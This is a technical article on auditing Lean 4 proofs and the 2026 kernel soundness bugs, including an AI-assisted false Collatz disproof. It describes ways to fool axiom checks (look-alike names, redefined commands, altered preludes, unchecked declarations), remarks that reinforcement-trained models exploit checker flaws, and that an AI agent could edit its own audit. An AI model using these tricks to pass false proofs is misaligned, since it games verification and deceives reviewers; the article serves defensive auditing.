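The new name includes the names of the theorem and the tactic, and clicking on it in the editor leads to the line that added the axiom. The axiom's type is the claim the reader has to trust. In an example from Lean's manual, the theorem `bigSum` uses `native_decide` to prove that the numbers from 0 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. Its report includes the axiom `bigSum._native.native_decide.ax_1`, and the command `#check` shows its type. A reader can confirm this claim with the formula 1,000 × 1,001 / 2.

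Few native computations are this easy to confirm, since authors use them when other methods are too slow. For `bv_decide`, the assertion is that a checking program accepted a certificate, which nobody can judge by eye. The new design also makes a compiler error more visible in the logic, because a wrong answer now produces a false axiom instead of being covered by a trivial one.

### Permitted lists written for older versions

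The change of names affects old audit scripts in different ways, depending on whether they list what they accept or what they ban:

| Script written for Lean 4.28 or earlier | Result for a `native_decide` proof since 4.29 |
|---|---|
| Accepts only the three standard axioms | Rejects it, as before |
| Also accepts `Lean.trustCompiler`, `Lean.ofReduceBool` and `Lean.ofReduceNat` | Rejects a proof it used to accept |
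| Accepts everything except `sorryAx` and the compiler axioms | Accepts a proof it used to reject |

Only the script with a list of banned names fails silently. It would also have missed any custom axiom in earlier versions, which is a good reason to list permitted axioms instead. Old names such as `Lean.trustCompiler` still need attention, because a definition in the manual for Lean 4.34.0-rc1 calls `Lean.reduceNat` directly and so depends on that axiom. The Lean Language Reference describes this machinery as deprecated and due for removal.

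The manual's instructions for reading a report, in the edition for Lean 4.32.0-rc1, still give `Lean.trustCompiler` as the sign of native computation and attribute any other unfamiliar axiom to a custom declaration. A reader who followed them would mistake `bigSum._native.native_decide.ax_1` for a custom axiom, which is harmless because it would lead the reader to investigate.

In January 2026, Mathlib's daily nanoda check permitted four axioms, the fourth being `Lean.trustCompiler`. Hanson (2026) asked about this one in *Why does the daily Nanoda check allow `Lean.trustCompiler`?* and noted that the check would still catch a `native_decide` proof, because `Lean.ofReduceBool` was not permitted. `Lean.trustCompiler` is only a proof of `True`, so permitting it does not by itself let any native result through.

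Projects that want to allow native computation now need a rule that covers axiom names they can't list in advance. Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, the documentation of AXLE's verifier, tells users of Lean 4.28 and earlier to permit the three compiler axioms by name. For 4.29 and later, it suggests a pattern that matches every native axiom of a given theorem, but it advises against patterns for untrusted code because an attacker can choose a matching name. Version 1.9.0, dated October 14, 2026 in Axiom Math's *Changelog* (2026), adds an option that accepts the axioms from `bv_decide` and still rejects all others. The option is off by default and has no effect before Lean 4.29, when `bv_decide` and `native_decide` relied on the same axioms.

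### What native computation adds to the trusted base

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must work correctly for the proof to be reliable. For an ordinary proof, the main program in that base is the kernel. Native computation adds the whole compiler, along with annotations that make the compiler substitute other code for the definition the kernel uses.

Lean has these annotations because definitions that are convenient for proofs are often slow to run. `implemented_by` makes the compiler substitute another Lean function, and `extern` makes it call a function written in another language, such as C. Neither requires a proof that the replacement gives the same results. If someone replaces a slow sorting function with a fast one that mishandles empty lists, `native_decide` can prove a false theorem, because the compiled code returns a different answer from the one the logical definition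 implies. The Lean Language Reference says that the equivalence of every such replacement in the libraries becomes part of the trusted code base. It describes the extra code for `bv_decide` as fixed and vetted, but the extra code for `native_decide` includes whatever annotations the project and its libraries contain.

A second checker normally guards against errors in the first, but it can't do this for native computation. External checkers work from stored declarations and don't have access to Lean's compiler, so they can't repeat the computation. Since Lean 4.29, the result is an ordinary axiom. A checker can confirm that the theorem follows from the axiom, but it can't verify the axiom itself. The manual advises against native computation for proofs that need independent checking.

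One alternative is `decide +kernel`, which leaves the evaluation to the kernel and adds no axiom for it. AXLE's proof-repair tool attempts this substitution automatically. Since version 1.3.0 (June 2026), the tool keeps the original tactic and warns the user if the substitution fails. Kernel evaluation is slower, and it can get stuck on procedures defined by well-founded recursion, because evaluating them means reducing the proof that the recursion ends.

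### The axiom behind a compiler replacement

A safer annotation, `csimp`, replaces one function with another only if the author supplies a theorem that they are equal. *Axioms used by csimp are not reported* (Wieser, March 2025) showed that the audit does not list the axioms behind this theorem. Wieser justified a replacement with a theorem that rested on a false axiom, then used `native_decide` to prove a false equation. The audit listed `Lean.ofReduceBool` but omitted the false axiom.

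The search misses the false axiom because the theorem's type and proof term refer only to the original function. The theorem that justifies the replacement is in a table that the compiler uses, so the search never reaches it.

Kim Morrison proposed that `csimp` reject theorems with nonstandard axioms. Wieser thought a ban excessive and preferred a warning that such a replacement is no safer than `implemented_by`. Morrison wanted the warning to ignore `sorryAx`, but Wieser objected that an author could then hide an unfinished proof behind a replacement and still appear to have finished the theorem. Wieser filed the problem as issue 7463 in Lean's repository.

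It is unclear whether Lean's developers have fixed this gap. Lean's documentation of `csimp` from late November 2026 describes an optional warning about older code that may still call the slow function, but no check on axioms. The 4.29 redesign does not close the gap by itself, because the new axiom also refers to the original function. It does let a reader see the equation assumed on the basis of the computation, which helps when the equation is plainly false.

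The gap cannot turn a failure into a pass under the default permitted list, because native computation always adds an axiom that is not on the list. It matters to projects that allow native computation, which can cover it by running `#print axioms` on each `csimp` theorem in the project and its libraries.

### Running the test in every build

An audit that someone must remember to run will eventually miss a change. Authors can use `#guard_msgs` for a few important theorems, but it compares the output exactly, so the build also fails when a proof stops using an axiom. With the `substring` option, the command checks only that the output contains the expected text, not that the axioms are a subset of the permitted list. If the expected text is the start of the list, up to `Quot.sound`, Breitner's new report for `bv_axiomCheck` passes despite the extra axiom at the end.

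A larger project can apply the subset test to everything at once. In outline:

```text
permitted := {propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound}
targets   := all declarations to audit
if targets is empty, fail
for each declaration d in targets:
    extra := axioms(d) minus permitted
    if extra is not empty, print d and extra, and fail
```

*Binary Belief Propagation Fixed Points* (Watanabe, 2026) studies an algorithm for approximate calculation with networks of related variables. Its three main theorems have Lean proofs, written with the help of language models. The project uses Lean 4.36.0-rc2, and its default build runs an audit called `ResponseAudit`, so `lake build` both checks the library and tests its axioms. The audit examines every declaration whose name begins with `BetheGeometry.Response`, including private and automatically generated ones, and follows all their dependencies. It fails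 if it finds any axiom outside the standard three, so it rejects any audited proof that depends on `sorry` or `native_decide`.

The audit reports 6,709 declarations and 5,452 theorems for the published revision. Printing these counts is a useful precaution because an audit that selects declarations by prefix might find nothing to examine, and pass, if someone renamed them. A count of zero would reveal the problem. Examining every declaration with the right prefix also catches things that a search from the final theorem would miss, such as a `csimp` theorem with an unexpected axiom.

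The prefix also limits the audit. Watanabe notes that a passing result certifies this development and not every file in the repository. The audit covers a declaration without the prefix only if a selected declaration depends on it. Anyone who can edit the build, including an AI agent working on the proofs, can also change the prefix or the permitted list, so a reviewer should read the audit script along with its result. The paper's worked numerical example is not part of the Lean development. Watanabe checks it with separate code that uses exact rational interval arithmetic, so its correctness does not depend on any axiom in the report, and a passing audit provides no evidence for it.

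## Axioms hidden behind look-alike names

Watanabe's audit, like the others described so far, compares names. If a report lists `propext`, the auditor assumes it is Lean's standard axiom. But the report doesn't show what the axiom states, so a false axiom can go undetected if its name looks right to the auditor or passes the script's check.

Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, proposed an official tool for checking untrusted proofs. In the replies, Thomas Zhu set out what an axiom report should guarantee. Suppose a theorem has type `C`, and the report lists axioms whose types are `A1` to `An`. Then it should be possible to prove the following without using any axioms:

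```text
A1 → A2 → ... → An → C
```

This formula contains only types. The axioms' names matter because they let a reader look up the types. If one of the types is `False`, the implication is no evidence for `C`.

In *Cheating detection in Lean?*, Baliuka (2023) imagined someone claiming a prize for proving the Riemann hypothesis with a short file that imports another, perhaps millions of lines long. Johan Commelin recommended checking it with `#print axioms`. Jason Yuen then posted a proof that 2 + 2 = 5. Its only axiom had type `False`, so in Zhu's terms Yuen had proved only `False → 2 + 2 = 5`. The axiom's name looked like `propext` but had the Greek letter omicron in place of the Latin "o", so the report seemed to list only `propext`.

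Yuen's proof was a demonstration, and there appears to be no documented case of a person or a language model using a disguised axiom to pass off a false proof. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) counts unsound axioms among the common faults of AI-generated proofs, but these are undisguised, and an ordinary list of permitted axioms catches them. Disguised axioms could still turn up. In Rute's discussion, the developer of SafeVerify, a tool that compares submitted proofs with reference statements, warned that a model trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any flaw it finds in the checker that rewards it.

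### How Lean builds and prints names

In Lean 4, a name is a sequence of components, each of which is either text or a number. `Classical.choice` has two text components, and Lean adds the dot when it prints the name. Ordinary identifiers can't contain spaces or many symbols, but an author can put almost any text into a component by enclosing it in the marks « and ». `«Classical.choice»` is therefore a name with one component that contains a dot, and it is unrelated to `Classical.choice`.

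Lean also changes the names of `private` declarations, which other files cannot normally refer to. It adds a prefix made of `_private`, the module's name and a number. According to Lean's chapter on axioms, `private` has the same meaning for an axiom as for any other declaration. The table shows how Lean stores some names that a reader could confuse:

| Name | Components |
|---|---|
| `Classical.choice` | `Classical`, `choice` |
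| `«Classical.choice»` | `Classical.choice` |
| `propext` | `propext` |
| `propext`, private to the module `Main` | `_private`, `Main`, 0, `propext` |
| `Geometry.propext` | `Geometry`, `propext` |

Lean can print some of these names identically. Its standard conversion from names to text restores the « and » marks where a component needs them, but a programmer can turn this off for tidier output. The pretty-printer, which formats expressions for people to read, hides the private prefix unless the option `pp.privateNames` is on. It also shortens names based on the current namespace, a prefix shared by related declarations. Inside the namespace `Geometry`, it can print `Geometry.propext` as `propext` unless `pp.fullNames` is on.

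Yuen's example works without any of these settings. Lean allows most Greek letters in ordinary identifiers because mathematicians use them, and in many fonts omicron looks exactly like "o". Their Unicode numbers differ, with 03BF for omicron and 006F for "o". In UTF-8, Yuen's name takes eight bytes instead of the genuine name's seven.

### Comparing names by program

People can't reliably see such differences, but a program can detect them, as Yuen pointed out. A reader who has only a printed report can search it for characters outside the basic Latin set. The three permitted names contain only unaccented Latin letters and dots, so any other letter in an apparently standard name is a warning sign.

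A script that compares printed text exactly will catch the omicron, but it may still confuse names that differ only in something the printer left out, such as the « and » marks or a private prefix. Looser comparisons make more mistakes. A script will accept `Geometry.propext` if it searches for `propext` anywhere in the output or checks only the part of a name after the last dot.

Normalizing the text first, which replaces special characters with their ordinary equivalents, can make two different names match. Lean accepts some mathematical script letters in identifiers, and one common form of normalization turns these into plain letters. Normalization also leaves the Greek omicron unchanged, so it doesn't reveal an omicron used in place of a Latin "o".

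The remedy is to compare the names as Lean stores them. A trusted script can write its permitted list like this:

```lean
def permitted : List Lean.Name :=
  [``propext, ``Classical.choice, ``Quot.sound]
```

The double backquotes make Lean resolve each entry to an existing declaration when it compiles the script, so a misspelled entry causes an error. The script then checks whether each name that `collectAxioms` returns is in this list, comparing names component by component. The auditor should compile the script without importing the submission, so that the submission can't affect which declarations the entries refer to.

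Checkers written in other languages usually read the list of permitted axioms from a configuration file, which can hold only text. Bailey (2024), in *An external Lean 4 checker (and a book)*, announced a version of nanoda that does this, with a list of strings such as `"Classical.choice"`. Such a checker must either split each string into components or convert the names it finds into text. Splitting is safer because conversion might give two different names the same text.

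Bailey's example configuration also leaves any other axiom out of the checked environment instead of stopping with an error. This lets the checker ignore `sorryAx`, which is in Lean's core library whether or not a proof uses it. A proof that did use it should fail the check, because the checker would not find the axiom.

### A genuine name on a different axiom

Comparing names component by component doesn't catch an axiom that has a permitted name but a different type. Such an axiom is hard to introduce in an ordinary development because every Lean file by default imports the standard prelude, the basic library that declares the three permitted axioms, so their names are already taken. Commelin noted in Baliuka's discussion that Lean reports an error if an imported file tries to redefine something in Mathlib, and the same protection applies here. The names become available only if a development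 omits the standard prelude, by starting a file with the keyword `prelude`, or if the submitter supplies an altered copy of Lean's library.

The kernel would not detect the substitution, because it has no record of what `propext` should state. It would accept an axiom with that name and the type `False`. The kernel does check that an axiom's type is a type. Lean's *Test "tutorial/011_nonTypeAxiom"*, a test case for proof checkers, explains that without this check, an axiom with some other term in that position could later count as a proof of anything the kernel finds equal to that term.

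Many tools check axioms only by name. For example, a SafeVerify README on Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes collecting the axioms with Lean's own search and comparing them with a list called `AllowedAxioms`. To rule out a substitution, an audit also has to compare types with a trusted copy of the standard library:

```text
for each axiom the theorem depends on:
    if its name is not permitted, fail
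    compare its universe parameters and type with the trusted copy
    compare every declaration its type mentions, directly or indirectly
```

The last step is necessary because the same printed type can have a different meaning in another development. The type of `Classical.choice` is `Nonempty T → T`, and in standard Lean a proof of `Nonempty T` must contain an element of `T`. An altered library could define `Nonempty T` so that it holds for every `T`. `Classical.choice` would then supply an element of every type, including a proof of `False`, while its printed type stayed the same. The comparison is short for the three permitted axioms because their types mention only a few basic definitions.

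Axiom Math's verifier applies a similar rule to custom axioms. Users can permit axioms declared in the trusted statement file. A submission that uses one must redeclare it with the same name, universe parameters and type, and the verifier compares the types exactly as written. By default, the verifier also replaces the submission's imports with a standard header, which should prevent the submission from importing an altered library.

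It is less clear whether Comparator compares the types of permitted axioms. Rute (2025) asked about the tool in *FRO's new verifier* while Henrik Böving was still developing it at the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. Böving said that it checks the submission's axioms against the permitted list and compares the declarations used in the target statement with those in the trusted challenge file. When Joseph Myers asked about a submission with an altered prelude, Böving replied that Comparator would detect the change, except possibly in a part of the prelude that the challenge didn't use. For most challenges, `propext` would be in such a part, because few statements mention it. Böving considered this an unlikely attack.

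The tool has since become stricter. According to the July 2026 version of Lean FRO's *Comparator* README, it always compares the core declarations that have special meaning to the kernel, and both files must import the default prelude. These requirements don't clearly cover the permitted axioms, because the kernel has no special rules for them. The README describes the axiom check only as a comparison with the permitted list.

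*Does anyone use Comparator?* (Rute, 2025) asked for users' experiences, and James Hanson replied with a log from January 2026. In the log, Comparator exports the target theorem and the three permitted axioms from the trusted challenge file. It most likely exports the axioms to compare them with the submission's versions, but the log ends before any comparison. The README and the log therefore make it probable that Comparator compares the axioms' types, but they don't establish it.

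Auditors who depend on this can test their copy of Comparator with a submission in which a permitted axiom has a harmless but different type. They could also add to the challenge a theorem whose statement mentions all three axioms. Comparator compares every declaration that a target statement uses, so this should make it compare the axioms too.

### Permitting axioms by pattern

Projects that allow native computation may permit its axioms by name pattern, since Lean 4.29 and later give each one a different name. For `native_decide`, Axiom Math suggests the pattern `<theorem_name>._native.native_decide.*`, where the asterisk matches any ending, but warns against using it on untrusted code.

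A pattern gives weaker protection than a list of the three standard names. Those names already belong to declarations in the prelude, so a submitter can't normally reuse them. A pattern also accepts unused names, so a submitter can declare an axiom of any type under one of them.

Checking the general form of the type isn't enough either. A genuine `native_decide` axiom asserts that some Boolean expression equals `true`, but a forged one can assert the same about an expression that is false. To accept these axioms from an untrusted source, an auditor has to re-evaluate each expression on a trusted installation, and still has to trust the compiler and any replacement code it uses.

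In AXLE, users enter these patterns in the `permitted_sorries` option, which is mainly meant to exempt helper lemmas that the author hasn't proved yet. AXLE ignores errors and unpermitted axioms inside any theorem listed there. A broad pattern could therefore exempt more than the user intended, so it's best to name the theorem in full.

A tool based on Zhu's formula could make such assumptions visible by turning each nonstandard axiom into a hypothesis of the theorem and having a checker verify the result. A theorem proved with `native_decide` would then begin "if this expression equals `true`", whatever the axiom was called. Zhu's proposal would leave the three standard axioms as they are. Converting them would be awkward because `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound` apply in every universe, but a hypothesis applies only in a fixed one.

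### Reports produced inside the submitted file

Even a correct comparison doesn't help if the submitter controls the report. Lean's syntax is extensible, so a file can define new commands and change existing ones, including `#print axioms`, as Niels Voss pointed out in the discussion of Rute's proposal. A submitter could make the command print the three standard names for any theorem. A `#guard_msgs` test in the same file would then pass, because it compares only the printed messages.

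Auditors can run the query more safely from their own file, where they control the options and the current namespace. But importing the submission also imports its syntax, so an altered command can still take effect in the auditor's file. In Baliuka's discussion, Eric Wieser suggested loading the submission from another Lean program and extracting the proof directly, without relying on the submission's syntax. That program can run a trusted copy of `collectAxioms` and compare the names and types.

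The program also has to load the submission safely. Wieser warned that a file can run arbitrary code when it is imported and might interfere with the memory the kernel uses. In Rute's discussion, Mario Carneiro raised a similar concern about code that runs when Lean sets up an environment. An auditor should keep such code from running in the process that makes the decision.

Reading the type of an unfamiliar axiom carries a similar risk, because the submission may have changed the notation Lean uses to display it. According to The Lean Language Reference, some external checkers can print expressions in a raw form that such changes don't affect.

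*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI models on mathematical conjectures, uses separate containers (isolated software environments) for writing and checking proofs. The model writes its proof in the first container, with full command-line access. Comparator checks the proof in the second, using a clean copy of Lean and the benchmark's own statement of the conjecture. Neither container has network access. The model can change any command in its own container without affecting the axiom check that counts, which runs in the second.

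## Declarations the kernel never checked or checked wrongly

A proof can be invalid even if its axiom report comes from a clean container and lists only genuine axioms. `#print axioms` relies on the kernel having type-checked every declaration correctly, but Lean can store a declaration without a kernel check, and the kernel can check one incorrectly.

The table shows four ways the false statement `2 = 5` could enter the environment.

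| How `2 = 5` got there | Stored value | Axiom report |
|---|---|---|
| Someone declared it as an axiom | None | The axiom's name |
| Someone wrote `sorry` for the proof | A term that uses `sorryAx` | `sorryAx` |
| A metaprogram stored it as a theorem, unchecked, with a proof of `2 = 2` | The proof of `2 = 2` | No axioms |
| A proof exploited a bug in the kernel | A term that the kernel should have rejected | Only the axioms that the term happens to use, possibly none |

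An axiom or a `sorry` leaves a name for the search to find, but a missing or mistaken check leaves nothing. (Rocq, by contrast, records the use of its own switches that disable checks.)

### Skipping the check

Lean's `debug.skipKernelTC` option turns off the kernel's type check. The Lean Language Reference rules this setting out of honest proof attempts. Lean's programming interface also has low-level functions, such as `addDeclWithoutChecking`, that let a metaprogram add a theorem unchecked.

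Proof assistants have ordinary reasons to provide ways to add declarations without checking them. Lean does this whenever it imports a library, since rechecking all of Mathlib at the top of every file would take far too long. The kernel has also done it internally. When it accepts an inductive type, it generates the type's recursor and, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*, installs it through a function that does not check it again. The `debug` in the option's name suggests that it is meant for Lean's own developers, who might want to measure how much of a build's time the kernel takes or find out whether the kernel is causing a failure.

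Even an honest author who turns off the kernel's check to save time risks accepting an invalid proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* describes a bug in `grind`, a tactic that automates routine reasoning. The tactic could treat two forms of the same binary number as different values, and in one case it built a proof that the kernel rejected. With the check off, Lean would have stored that proof as a theorem, and the axiom report would have shown nothing wrong.

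Searching the source for suspicious words does not reliably find skipped checks. Lean marks some functions `unsafe` because they can break the language's usual guarantees, but according to the manual, this marker is unrelated to whether someone can use a function dishonestly. The call that skips the check may also be in a dependency, or in a metaprogram that builds it indirectly.

A declaration can also go unchecked by accident. Lean continues elaborating a file while the kernel checks earlier theorems in the background. Since Lean 4.33.0, search tactics such as `exact?` can use those theorems before the kernel finishes checking them. If the kernel then rejects one, Lean should report an error, but this depends on Lean correctly tracking which checks are still running. The manual lists bugs in this tracking, and in the handling of imports, among the faults that an axiom report can miss. Rute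 argued in 2025 that an official checker should not rely on `#print axioms` or `collectAxioms`, partly because both are user-interface code that might contain bugs.

Replay catches most of these cases because it checks the stored theorem in a fresh run of the kernel. A kernel given a proof of `2 = 2` for the statement `2 = 5` will reject it. But if the kernel has a bug, replay through the same kernel usually repeats the mistake.

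### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture states that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Mathematicians have tried to prove it for nearly a century.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a repository containing a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) reports that the proof contained no `sorry`, that Lean's kernel accepted it, and that its axiom report was empty. The proof also passed nanoda, the independent checker written in Rust. By the usual tests it looked better than most of Mathlib, whose theorems often depend on all three standard axioms.

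Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the proof to a kernel bug, reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported it as issue 14576 in Lean's repository. `False` implies every statement, so the disproof had nothing to do with the Collatz procedure. Leonardo de Moura's postmortem, excerpted by skybrian on the discussion site Tildes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, says the developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and it was released in Lean 4.32.2, dated July 28.

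Brossard then built a separate demonstration that proves `0 = 1` in Lean 4.31.0 at trust level zero, the strictest setting. The axiom report listed no axioms for the theorem, and the stored proof also passed a replay. The false declarations passed the kernel's normal check, so he did not need `sorry`, `debug.skipKernelTC`, an unchecked addition or a tampered .olean file.

### What the kernel failed to check

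The bug was in the part of the kernel that handles inductive types. *Trust* and similar guides describe the kernel as a program that compares a term with a type, but it has other jobs. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing Lean checkers, also lists checking that a type's constructors fit its specification and generating its recursors. These jobs are harder when a type is *nested*, meaning that it appears inside another type in its own definition. Here is a harmless example:

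```lean
inductive Labelled (A : Type) (n : Nat) where
  | mk : A → Labelled A n

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | branch : Labelled Tree 5 → Tree
```

`Labelled A n` holds one element of type `A` and has the number `n` as a label. A `Tree` is either a leaf or a branch that contains a `Labelled Tree 5`, so the definition of `Tree` uses `Tree` inside `Labelled`. The kernel replaces `Labelled Tree 5` with a temporary auxiliary type, then checks `Tree` and the auxiliary type together as two types that refer to each other.

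The auxiliary type needs a constructor that takes a `Tree` because `mk` stores one, but it omits the 5 because `mk` stores no number. In the postmortem's terms, `n` is a *phantom* parameter, one that no constructor field mentions. The kernel checked the auxiliary type but not the original expression `Labelled Tree 5`, so it never checked the 5. If someone had replaced the 5 with an expression of the wrong type, the kernel would have checked the same auxiliary type.

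Ordinary source code can't trigger the bug. If an author writes text where the 5 should be, the elaborator reports a type error before the declaration reaches the kernel. Only a metaprogram that sends the declaration directly to the kernel can bypass the elaborator's check. But once the kernel had accepted an ill-typed expression, its later steps relied on a type the expression did not have, which was enough to derive `False`.

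The postmortem calls this an implementation bug rather than a flaw in Lean's theory, so Carneiro's 2019 consistency proof is unaffected. The fix makes the kernel type-check the arguments it used to drop.

Published accounts disagree about the cause. Brossard's advisory says that the kernel did not check whether *projections*, expressions that take a field out of a structure, named the right structure. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists this as one fault and the unchecked arguments as another. The postmortem's explanation fits the fix better. The repair in 4.32.2 only added a type check for the dropped arguments. This stopped the proof, which suggests that the kernel could already detect the bad projection when it checked one. Lean 4.33.0 later added a check on projection names when the kernel compares two projections, but its release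 notes class this as hardening.

The advisory, dated August 2, is also out of date in recommending a nightly build. It says that no stable release contains the fix, although 4.32.2 was already available. VulnCheck lists every version before 4.32.2 as affected, along with the pre-release 4.33.0-rc1. Rapid7's vulnerability catalogue lists the bug as *CVE-2026-72844*.

### How the same proof passed a second checker

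Nanoda did not have the bug that Gopinathan reported, because it checked the argument that Lean's kernel ignored. But older versions of nanoda did not verify the structure name in a projection. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug separately, and nanoda's fix came out a week before the Lean report. Kumar's proof passed a version of nanoda that was a week old.

The proof exploited both bugs with one expression. Lean's kernel never examined the argument, so that position could hold anything at all. The proof put a malformed projection there, which the old nanoda examined and accepted:

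| Checker | Did it check the argument? | Did it notice the malformed projection? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel before 4.32.2 | No | It never looked | Accepted |
| Nanoda, one week old | Yes | No | Accepted |
| Nanoda, current at the time | Yes | Yes | Rejected |
| Lean's kernel from 4.32.2 | Yes | Yes | Rejected |

This makes the Lean bug more dangerous than an ordinary one. People use two checkers because a mistake that gets past one is unlikely to get past the other by chance, but someone may design a deceptive proof to get past both. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, this bug lets a proof exploit it and an unrelated bug in an external checker at the same time. The bug also worked against Comparator. The release notes therefore urge anyone who has to allow for malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

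It is unclear whether the AI system found the nanoda bug independently. According to the postmortem, Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that several people were finding such bugs at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had recently become available.

Brossard concluded that rechecking with an independent checker was not enough to catch this flaw. The postmortem concludes that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. Brossard was right about the version of nanoda that Kumar used, but an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof even before anyone knew about the Lean bug. The case therefore supports using a second checker if the auditor keeps it current.

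A second checker can share the official kernel's bugs if its code was ported from the kernel. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a complete type checker written in Lean, which can check all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Writing it in Lean lets people prove theorems about the checker, and Carneiro reports a proof that parts of it are correct. But lean4lean's treatment of inductive types is a port of the official kernel's, and it had the same bug.

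The Lean Kernel Arena, which runs many checkers on a shared set of test files, now includes a version of Gopinathan's example. In the results for Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, 15 of 19 entries reject the file, including nanoda, lean4lean and the current official kernel. The official kernel from Lean 4.28.0 accepts it, as does an entry called `parse-only`, whose name suggests that it does no type checking.

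### Bugs that need hostile code beside the kernel

The Collatz case was one of several kernel bugs that Lean's developers fixed that summer. For an auditor, the most useful distinction is whether a false proof works only while hostile code runs in the same process as the kernel.

Such code can interfere with the kernel's surroundings or give it data that no normal file would contain. Comparator protects against this by exporting the finished proof and checking it in a separate process, where the false proof fails if the bug depends on the original process. Other bugs are triggered by the declaration itself. A metaprogram still has to construct that declaration, as in the Collatz case, but the exported copy is enough to make a fresh kernel accept the false proof.

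The table sorts the soundness bugs described in the notes for 4.32.1, 4.32.2 and 4.33.0. A *soundness bug* is one that could let the kernel accept a false theorem.

| Fix | First listed in | What went wrong | Needs hostile code in the kernel's process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14498 | 4.32.1 | The kernel accepted an opaque constant whose value contained a free variable | Yes |
| 14609 | 4.33.0 | A fault in the module system | Yes |
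| 14616 | 4.33.0 | User-chosen names could clash with names the kernel generates for nested types | Yes |
| 14577 | 4.32.2 | The kernel did not check some arguments of nested types (the Collatz bug) | No |
| 14613 | 4.33.0 | The kernel did not recognize some universe levels that can turn out to be `Prop` | No |

A *free variable* is one that nothing in the expression introduces, like the `x` in `x + 1`. The kernel uses free variables as temporary placeholders, but a finished declaration should not contain any. The kernel already rejected them in definitions and theorems but did not check for them in opaque constants. Patrick Hulin found this gap with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* says that the gap opened no new line of attack, because hostile code in the same process already had "other, blunter" ways to make Lean accept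 a bad proof. These include the facilities for adding unchecked theorems. Lean 4.33.0 blocks more ways for free variables to get through, and its notes describe these as a possible soundness issue that does not affect Comparator.

The two bugs that survive export are the more serious ones for anyone who receives proofs from strangers, because neither an axiom report nor a replay through the unpatched kernel would reveal them. According to the notes for 4.33.0, they affect Comparator unless the user also runs an external checker such as nanoda.

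### Bugs found by OpenAI's models

Lean 4.33.1, released on August 21, fixed three more routes to a proof of `False`. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* credits all three reports to Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models. According to these notes, each route needs a deliberately constructed input, so the bugs matter for checking untrusted proofs but not for a project that elaborates only its own code.

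The first involved a shortcut for comparing expressions. The kernel constantly checks whether two expressions are equal by computation. Its test is sound, so it does not accept unequal expressions as equal, but it is incomplete and sometimes misses equal ones. It might therefore confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but fail on A and C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had already found equal. If it compared A with B and B with C first, it would then accept A and C as equal because they were in the same group.

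That answer was correct, since A and C were equal, but the kernel's result for the same comparison could change from one step to the next. A crafted input used this to make the kernel generate a recursor whose type disagreed with its computation rule, which specifies what the recursor returns for each constructor. An OpenAI agent turned the flaw into two exploits, and nanoda catches both. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, another test in the Arena, records that affected kernels generate the same broken recursor on replay. Checkers that construct their own recursor reject the file. The fix stores the result of each comparison separately, without grouping.

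The second bug made the kernel skip, in some cases, its rule against extracting data from a proof. Lean needs this rule because it treats all proofs of a proposition as equal. For example, one proof that some natural number is less than 5 might use 0 and another might use 1. If a program could extract the number, these equal proofs would have to give equal numbers, so 0 would equal 1. The kernel applies the rule only to expressions it has identified as proofs. When the type it inferred for an expression was too complicated to simplify fully, it treated the expression as not a proof. It now rejects such expressions.

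Nanoda, though written independently, also accepted this false proof. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have the bug. In the Collatz case, lean4lean was affected and an up-to-date nanoda was not. Neither checker can therefore safely replace the other, but running both would have caught each proof.

The third bug was in Lean's runtime, not its logic. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory so that it can free objects that are no longer in use. An input could push this 32-bit counter past its limit, and on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, the runtime could then free an object that the kernel was still using. An attacker could extend this into a proof of `False`. Nanoda does not use Lean's runtime and was unaffected. Lean4lean is written in Lean and uses the same runtime, so it probably offers less protection against this kind of bug.

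Lean 4.33.1 also reduced the kernel's exposure to errors in GMP, an external library for arithmetic with very large whole numbers. Older versions of GMP have bugs that can make Lean produce incorrect results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had used one of those versions. Lean now requires GMP 6.3.0 or newer, and the kernel does not compute numbers that take up more than 128 MB unless the user raises the limit. A proof that depends on a large calculation in the kernel also depends on GMP, but the axiom report does not list it.

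In the same release, the kernel also type-checks each generated recursor, which previously went unchecked, and confirms that its computation rules return values of the declared type. According to the release notes, this check rejects only declarations that were already malformed. It would catch a recursor like the one in the first exploit even if some other, still unknown bug had produced it.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reported a string-handling fault in September 2026. The fault relied on compiled code disagreeing with Lean's logic, not on a kernel bug, and the axiom report listed the resulting `native_decide` axiom.

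### Reading a clean report after 2026

The notes from 4.32.1 to 4.33.1 describe eight soundness bugs, fixed within about a month. People had begun finding old bugs faster, in several of these cases with AI models. Brossard lists every Lean 4 version up to 4.31.0 as affected by the Collatz bug, and the comparison bug was already present in 4.28.0. After the Collatz case, de Moura commented, "This is going to keep happening," and said that AI systems are very good at exploiting soundness bugs in kernels.

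*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz case, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, not only in Lean.

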